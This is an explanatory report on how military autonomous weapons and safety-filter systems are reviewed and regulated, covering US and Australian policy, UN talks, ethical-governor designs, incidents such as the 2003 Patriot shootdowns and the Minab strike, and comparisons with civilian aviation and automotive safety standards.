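Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Before development, the officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review.

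Testing must be realistic, involve adversaries who adapt, and include analysis of unexpected behaviour. Before the weapon is fielded, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. After any later change, tests must confirm that the critical safety features still work. The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, and states that this doesn't mean never engaging targets.

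Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons under an operator's supervision that defend occupied bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking equipment such as incoming missiles
- similar weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

These exemptions reflect how little time a defender has, but speed also makes supervision difficult. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons when there is an urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI lists this rule among the notable AI provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

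The 2023 text revises a 2012 directive. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits. It is hard to judge how well the review works because the department has said little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog found some military AI projects don't closely follow the department's guidelines.

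### The directive's status in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and a review every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest whose contents can be confirmed.

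The Pentagon is pushing for faster deployment. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Gallego (2026) quoted the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents with hastily fielded systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for uncrewed forces to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. Reviewers would then have more weapons to review and less time for each.

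Some members of Congress want to write the limits into law, so that a department can't revise them on its own. A draft bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistent monitoring of deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons. It would make the directive's phrase binding but no more precise. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

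A supplier can also set limits, but only while the customer accepts them. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using Anthropic's Claude, or any other frontier model, in such weapons.

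### Australia's policy and the United Nations talks

Australia puts more weight on naming the person responsible. Its Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), released in March 2026, requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for every AI capability at each stage of its life. When the capability moves to a new officer, the department must document the transfer, and the outgoing officer must explain the risks and limitations.

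Australia has ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 requires it to review the legality of every new weapon. The policy requires staff to seek legal advice as early as possible. It is about as open on human control as the American directive, listing several models, from direct human oversight to machines working with machines, and leaving the officer to choose a suitable one. After an unlawful attack, investigators would know which officer to question, but not necessarily whether that officer had allowed the weapon too much freedom.

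Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group had a mandate to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The Congressional Research Service (2026) wrote in March that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The UN General Assembly can act by majority, and in December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. However, its resolutions can't bind states as a treaty would.

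The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale. A computer can check most of these limits, and they would also leave the weapon fewer judgments to make. For example, a weapon that may attack only warships, far from shore and for one hour, is unlikely to encounter civilian vehicles such as school buses.

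### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed building more of the law into the machine. His *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2007) describes an "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. Arkin's governor sits between the weapon and the software that proposes an attack, as a safety filter sits between an aircraft and its pilot.

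The governor first collects evidence about the target and its surroundings. It then compares the proposed attack with coded rules from the law of war and the rules of engagement, the military's orders on when troops may fire. Some rules are prohibitions, such as "do not attack a cemetery", and others are obligations, such as an order to destroy a certain kind of target. The logic is

permission to fire = (no prohibition applies) AND (at least one obligation applies)

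If no rule mentions the target, there is no obligation to attack and the weapon does not fire. An attack that passes this check goes to a second stage, which searches the available weapons and aim points for a combination that achieves the objective with acceptable civilian harm. If it finds none, the governor blocks the attack.

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan tested a prototype governor in simulation in 2009. One scenario followed a real case from Afghanistan, in which US forces held fire on Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The software also withheld fire, because the fighters were in a cemetery. This shows that its logic works when it has the right facts. The simulation supplied those facts, which would be the hardest thing to obtain in the field.

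Arkin bases his case on a comparison with people, arguing that a robot doesn't fire from fear or revenge and can hold its fire until it is shot at. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. The survey is good evidence that soldiers break the rules, but it provides little evidence about whether a machine would identify civilians as well as they do.

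Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, objects that no sensor detects whether someone is a civilian and that the law doesn't define "civilian" precisely enough to program. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) adds that proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would decide in a situation that programmers could not foresee. The governor partly addresses this because people assign each target a level of military necessity beforehand, and the acceptable harm rises with that level. But they have to make that judgement earlier, when they know less about who will be near the target.

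### Weapons that only refuse

In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons*, Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott argue for a "minimally just" weapon, which only recognises some of what is clearly unlawful. This requires much less of the machine than a "maximally just" weapon, which would work out what is lawful. People still choose the target, but the weapon checks for signs such as a red cross or a surrender, and refuses to attack or diverts if it finds one.

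Suppose that 10 of 1,000 attacks are about to hit something with a protected sign, and that the weapon detects 90% of real signs and falsely detects one in 1% of the other attacks. It would stop nine of the ten mistaken attacks and about ten of the other 990. Those ten unnecessary stops are nuisance activations, and most commanders would probably accept them.

An enemy could change this by painting red crosses on military vehicles. If one in five of the 990 other targets carried a false sign, the weapon would not fire on about 186 of them. Misusing the emblem already violates the law of war, but that wouldn't help troops whose weapons wouldn't fire. Commanders would want to be able to override the weapon's refusal, which would then serve only as a warning.

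Athena AI, an Australian product that grew out of this idea, classifies what a camera captures and warns an operator about non-combatants, protected symbols, injuries and signs of surrender. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) traces the product to a 2018 paper by Galliott and Scholz. The software also displays the probability of blast damage and a confidence level for each classification. One intended use is a strike on a vehicle driving through a town, where the people and buildings at risk change from second to second.

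A former military legal officer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions, and academics, defence scientists and industry staff reviewed them. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers then drew up a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team revises every six months. The team also keeps a matrix that lists ethical risks and the people responsible for reducing them. Each network can be traced to its training data and to its results on footage it wasn't trained on.

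This is a careful way to build such a tool, but Roberson and colleagues give no accuracy figures and report no trial of whether operators make better decisions with it. Bornstein works for the company that makes Athena AI, and most of the other authors, including Scholz, work for the centre that helped design it. Roberson and colleagues do describe plans for independent tests by Australia's defence science agency. A useful trial would include people the software misses, because an operator may take the absence of an alert as permission.

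### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators of the US Army's Patriot air defence system killed three friendly airmen during the invasion of Iraq. Two of them were the men aboard a Royal Air Force Tornado that a Patriot crew shot down on March 23, 2003, as it returned to Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were very broad and didn't match the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they couldn't see the wider air picture because their battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived.

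A person approved that shot, and a guardian with the same radar track and missing signal would have approved it too. A guardian with narrower criteria might have detected that the track didn't fit any missile Iraq was likely to fire. A link to another radar, or a rule protecting the routes that friendly aircraft used, might also have saved the crew. But a rule that withheld fire until a second sensor confirmed the threat could let a real missile destroy the battery.

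On April 2, 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lt. Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the system had displayed a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it could fire by itself once the launchers were ready.

A simple guardian could have caught this error by requiring a separate command to fire after any change from standby to ready. Such an interlock needs no legal judgement or image recognition. Checking the track against other radars might also have helped. The US Defense Science Board concluded in 2005 that Patriot needed more operator involvement, but more involvement would help only if operators had information that the software lacked and enough time to use it.

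A Patriot battery defending a base against missiles would probably be exempt from the current senior review, because an operator supervises it and its intended targets are equipment. It would still have to meet the directive's requirements for testing and a clear interface.

### The strike on the school in Minab

In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28, 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system from Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

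Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Software can process an old record exactly as its designers intended and still put a school on a target list, and a person can make the final decision but rely too heavily on that list. None of the public accounts establishes which of these happened.

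If the intelligence was out of date, many of the guardians described above would have allowed the strike. It would have passed a zone check and a check that the weapon was going where the commander intended. Arkin's governor would have found no prohibition if its map didn't show a school. A minimally just weapon is designed to detect protected signs, which schools rarely carry. Athena AI might have flagged children in a playground, but it would not have flagged them inside a classroom.

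A current list of schools would have caught the error, if the list and the target came from different sources. A rule about the age of the evidence might have caught it too. A computer can block the release of a weapon when the latest image is more than, say, 30 days old, or while a warning about the target remains unanswered, even though it can't decide whether a commander has done everything feasible to verify the target. Both rules cover part of the duty of precaution without requiring the machine to understand what a school is.

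### Relying on the machine's advice

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to check it. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check takes ten minutes, seven people on duty around the clock could keep up. If it takes an hour, 42 would be needed. This pace therefore doesn't rule out careful checks, but commanders have to provide enough qualified people and let them delay a strike.

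Even when they have time to decide, people tend to defer to a machine. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flying task with reliable instruments. Volunteers who also had a computer aid, which was usually right, missed events that it failed to report and followed its advice when the instruments contradicted it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those who knew the least tended to distrust it. Neither study tested people choosing targets in a war, so the size of the effect there is unknown, but the errors resemble those of the Patriot crews.

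### Could machine limits reduce unlawful harm?

Supporters of built-in limits have a strong argument that these can prevent plain mistakes. Many unlawful or accidental attacks happen because someone has the wrong building, an old photograph or a launcher in the wrong mode, not because they misjudged whether the military advantage justified the harm. A machine doesn't need legal judgement to block such an attack, and it doesn't tire after hundreds of targets.

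The objection that machines cannot make legal judgements is right about proportionality, and it is a strong argument against a weapon that chooses its own targets. It is much weaker against a weapon that can only refuse to attack, because the Protocol places the duty of precaution on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and a refusal leaves that duty with them.

The worry about wider use is harder to answer. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could make leaders readier to use force, and a reputation for being ethical could make them readier still. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 attacks harm civilians unlawfully, and ten of those involve a protected sign. If a weapon that refuses to attack protected signs stops nine of the ten, 91 remain. If commanders then felt safe enough to order 10% more similar attacks, the total would return to about 100. No published trial has measured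 whether commanders would order more attacks with such a weapon.

Designers can at least avoid encouraging operators to treat a classifier's result as permission to fire. The display can read "no protected sign detected" instead of "clear to fire", which would be a legal conclusion that the classifier's result doesn't establish.

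## How does this differ from safety in civilian autonomy?

Armed forces usually approve their own aircraft, whereas the maker of an airliner has to satisfy an outside regulator, the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe. But civilian practice varies. US carmakers certify their own cars, and the federal government steps in mostly after something goes wrong, although a state may require a permit for driverless cars.

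### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Airliner rules set a limit for each failure that could destroy the aircraft, such as losing all pitch control. As Hobbs and colleagues note, such a failure must be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived the figure from past accidents. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from failures of aircraft systems. If an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, each one's share is

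10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Testing alone can't demonstrate a rate of one failure per billion hours. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

Engineers therefore calculate the figure from component failure rates that they can measure. If three flight computers each fail once in 1,000 hours, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. A bug in software that all three share would invalidate this calculation. Civilian regulators address such bugs much as the US military standard does, by requiring rigorous development and testing instead of a probability of failure. Software gets a design assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. At the higher levels, developers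 must trace requirements down to the code and show that their tests exercise the code's structure.

Neural networks fit this system badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three industry engineers, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise every neuron in a network, so full coverage means almost nothing. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) raises the same traceability problem as the UK's JSP 936.

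An outside regulator doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing, which had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct such a fault. The FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026) now warns applicants that they may have to justify their assumptions about how crews recognise and respond to failures.

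### Car standards for hazards and safety arguments

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. For example, low sun can hide a pedestrian from a camera that is working as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard first published in 2022, covers such hazards, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. Engineers using ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car drives, and look for unknown ones through simulation and road tests. They stop when they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

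The dust that blocked the jet's terrain sensor in the valley is this kind of hazard. The method works best, though, when hazards occur by chance. If a test fleet used to meet a new hazard every 10,000 miles and now meets one every million, there are probably few common hazards left. But an enemy who discovers a rare one can recreate it on every mission. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to cybersecurity standards.

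UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, covers the whole safety argument. The developer writes a safety case, which explains why the vehicle is acceptably safe and links each claim to evidence. A claim that the car avoids pedestrians at night might rest on sensor tests, an analysis of sensor failures and records from the road. An independent assessor must review the case, and the developer must keep checking it against experience after launch. UL 4600 doesn't specify how safe the vehicle has to be. It dates from 2020, and the third edition came out in 2023. Both standards are voluntary, and US federal rules have traditionally let companies sell cars without following either.

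Britain's armed forces have long used safety cases, with mixed results. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe. The Ministry of Defence then set up the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the commands that fly the aircraft but still inside the ministry. So the military can move towards the civilian model without handing approval to a civilian body.

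### A standard for safety filters

ASTM F3269 is the civilian standard closest to guardian autonomy. The original, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was meant to help applicants show a civil aviation authority that a filter keeps an uncrewed aircraft's behaviour acceptably safe. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also allows a human to be either the primary controller or the backup. Its first two worked examples are ground collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot.

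The standard adds an input manager to the monitor, switch and backup of the Simplex design. These parts must reach the assurance level the safety assessment requires, but the primary controller doesn't have to. Developers can therefore use a car component in it, or software whose source code they can't get.

This makes safety depend mostly on the filter. Suppose an AI pilot makes a potentially catastrophic request once in 100 flight hours. To meet the airliner target, the filter could miss only one such request in ten million. The filter's logic is simple enough that engineers may be able to verify it to that standard, but the sensors feeding the filter would have to be just as dependable.

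Following the standard doesn't amount to approval. The FAA roadmap lists run time assurance as a research topic, including the questions of how confident anyone can be that the backup is safe and why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the primary controller. In the wall example, the backup can't be the primary controller because braking to a stop is safe but doesn't get the vehicle to its destination. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, assessed run time assurance among other methods and still recommended new standards and certification processes for AI.

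### Plans for machine learning in aviation

The FAA starts with individual applications and plans to generalise from them, whereas EASA is writing general rules first. An early test case for the FAA was a small Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the software is only level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would be enough and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", a document used to settle such questions for one project.

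The roadmap separates "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before flight, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It estimated in 2024 that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years, with learning systems taking longer. It scheduled the first general position papers for early 2026. At the end of March 2026, the FAA issues list still placed AI in a category with "no standards or guidance in place yet". The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft certification policy in late September, though work may have been in progress.

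EASA (2026) grades AI from level 0, which has no link to decisions, to level 3, where the system operates with little or no human intervention in real time. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply these specifications to each area of aviation. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that extends to level 3 and reinforcement learning. For now, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will accept machine learning only below levels A and B, and only if developers train it before flight on labelled examples.

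Both regulators are helping to write a joint industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), which are responsible for the standard, were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on December 31, 2026, and a companion document on reinforcement learning as due in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D. The FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a network instead of how the finished network performs.

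The network in the Have Leash plan would not qualify under EASA's initial limits because it learns by reinforcement and a mistake could cause a collision with another aircraft. A military test authority can still let it fly by accepting the risk and putting a safety pilot on board. The FAA's approach is similar in that it wants to gain experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones before allowing it near airline passengers.

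### Comparing the two

| | Civilian | Military |
|---|---|---|
| Approving authority | An outside regulator for airliners; mostly the maker for US cars, with state permits for some driverless ones | The service or ministry that will use the system |
| Tolerated risk | Set in advance for airliners, at about one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure | Whatever a named authority accepts, which can change with the mission |
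| Who is exposed | Passengers, other road users and people on the ground | Crews, friendly troops and civilians near the fighting |
| Fallback action | Pull over, or divert to an airport | Turn back, continue or be lost, each with its own danger |
| Available data | Large amounts from routine use | Few flights, often secret, and little from real combat |
| Public reporting of accidents | Largely compulsory, with independent investigations of major accidents | Partial, and mostly by the service itself |
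| Freedom to lose the vehicle | None with people on board, some for small drones | Often considerable for uncrewed vehicles |

An outside authority can bar a company's driverless cars from the road after a crash. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by the robotaxi company Cruise, which braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. After the YFQ-42A crash, by contrast, the aircraft's maker and its customer reviewed the problem together and resumed flying.

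Buyers can also push civilian makers to improve safety. Assaad's *Trustworthy Autonomy and AI in Safety-Critical Domains* gives the example of Australia's voluntary crash ratings, which lead carmakers to compete on safety. A combat drone may have only one possible buyer, and that buyer also wants range, speed and weapons.

Military operations can tolerate more risk than civilian ones when the mission justifies it. If the jet in the valley had a 2% chance of being lost but would remove a much greater danger to the helicopters, a commander could reasonably send it. An airline could not sell tickets for a flight with a 2% chance of crashing, even if the passengers urgently needed to travel.

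The pedestrian in San Francisco had no part in the decision to test driverless cars on her street. Soldiers accept some dangers as part of their job, but not all. The crew of the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 had accepted the risk of Iraqi fire, which is different from the risk that an ally's software would misclassify their aircraft. Civilians near a target have not accepted either risk.

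Pulling over is usually a good fallback for a car, even though it made the San Francisco crash worse. A combat aircraft has no equivalent, and neither does an airliner, which has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. An army truck can stop unless it is under fire. This row of the table therefore depends as much on the type of vehicle as on whether it is military or civilian.

The amount of operating data is a clearer difference. Waymo's robotaxis had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver by mid-2025. American drivers are involved in about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so robotaxis would have to drive about 230 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is lower. A large fleet can cover that distance. The X-62A had made only 21 AI flights by September 2023, and even a long peacetime record would not include an enemy's behaviour.

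Since 2021, US road safety regulators have required companies to report crashes of automated cars, and the regulators publish the data. The US Air Force publishes accident board reports on its most serious crashes, including the 2020 F-16 crash in Michigan. It keeps a separate safety investigation confidential so that witnesses will speak freely. The public learned details of the Navy's two drone boat accidents from Reuters.

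What a guardian should do depends on whether the vehicle can be sacrificed. On an airliner, saving the aircraft and saving the people are almost the same task. If an uncrewed jet is failing, the guardian's best option might be to crash it into an empty hillside before it reaches a village. Some civilian drones can also be sacrificed. The FAA roadmap suggests that level D may be enough for a system that could cause a small uncrewed aircraft to lose control, while the same failure on an airliner could require level A.

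### Ground collision avoidance outside fighters

Airliners carry systems that warn the crew about terrain. These warnings work better than they did in F-16s because airliners normally stay well away from the ground, so an early alarm is less likely to be a nuisance. Airliners also have two pilots, so one can usually respond if the other is confused or ill.

The F-16's automatic pull-up would be difficult to copy in an airliner. Airliner structures typically have to withstand only about 2.5 g in a manoeuvre, and some passengers may not be wearing seat belts. A 2 g pull-up leaves 1 g to bend the flight path upwards, compared with 4 g in a 5 g pull-up, so an airliner would need about four times the height to recover from the same shallow dive at the same speed. The system would therefore have to act earlier, perhaps during a normal approach to an airport in the mountains.

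Many small drones, by contrast, climb too slowly to get over a ridge. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center adapted the idea for a small drone and described the flight tests in 2015. Its software could turn the drone left or right as well as take it over the terrain, so it could wait longer before acting and had fewer nuisance activations. It ran on a smartphone that also held compressed terrain data for the entire Earth. The tests showed that the system needn't be heavy or expensive, but they were demonstrations and produced no service record like the F-16's.

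Other civilian guardians are already in use. In 2020, the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland for a light aircraft. If the pilot can no longer fly, a passenger can start Autoland with a button, and it selects an airport and lands. The FAA's issues list also covers autopilots that carry out an emergency descent or stay engaged during a manoeuvre to avoid another aircraft. Applicants may need a separate agreement with the FAA for each design.

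Military and civilian autonomy also share ideas through research. Parallel autonomy came to the Air Force from work on cars. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which helps to lead Guardian Autonomy, also developed ACAS X, the newest civilian system for avoiding mid-air collisions. According to the FAA roadmap, ACAS X uses machine-learned risk models instead of rules that engineers designed for particular scenarios. The laboratory and the defence company Raytheon are both on the team for the NASA University Leadership Initiative's *Safe Aviation Autonomy*, a project to detect when learned software is uncertain and transfer control to trusted software.

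Safety methods transfer between military and civilian systems more easily than the evidence that they work. Auto GCAS's record in F-16s supports the general design, but a regulator assessing it on a light aircraft would need new data on that aircraft's climb performance, its sensors and how its pilots fly.

### Do military systems simply accept more risk?

In combat, military operators often accept more risk than civilian operators would. But most military flying is training, where they can be as cautious as civilian operators. The AI in the X-62A flew with safety pilots on board, and the YFQ-42A stayed on the ground for more than six weeks after its crash. Some military aircraft also have civilian certification, including the Air Force's KC-46 tanker, which Boeing developed from its 767 airliner.

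The contrast is even weaker in shared airspace. In January 2025 a US Army helicopter on a training flight collided with an airliner near Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The airliner had civilian certification, but that did not cover the helicopter's behaviour. An uncrewed military jet that crosses civilian routes also puts passengers at risk, so there is a strong case for holding it to something close to the civilian standard while it does.

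Civilian flying isn't uniformly cautious either. US general aviation, which is mostly private, business and training flights, has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. This rate includes accidents from every cause, so it isn't directly comparable with the one-in-a-billion target for a single failure. But it is far more risk than airline passengers would tolerate.

Civilian systems also face deliberate attack. According to the FAA issues list, makers need special conditions to install laser-based missile defences on civil aircraft, and may need them if outsiders can send data to systems required for safe flight. Missiles have brought down airliners, including Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, when 298 people died. In San Francisco in 2023, protesters exploited the caution of robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which immobilised them.

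Military risk tolerance changes more from one mission to the next than civilian risk tolerance does. An uncrewed jet may cross an airliner's route one day and fly up a defended valley the next. Its guardian could have a peacetime setting with wide margins and a combat setting that only a named commander can select. Testers would need separate evidence for each setting and for the switch between them. A wrong setting can be as dangerous as a faulty sensor, as in the Patriot shootdown of Lt. White's F/A-18.
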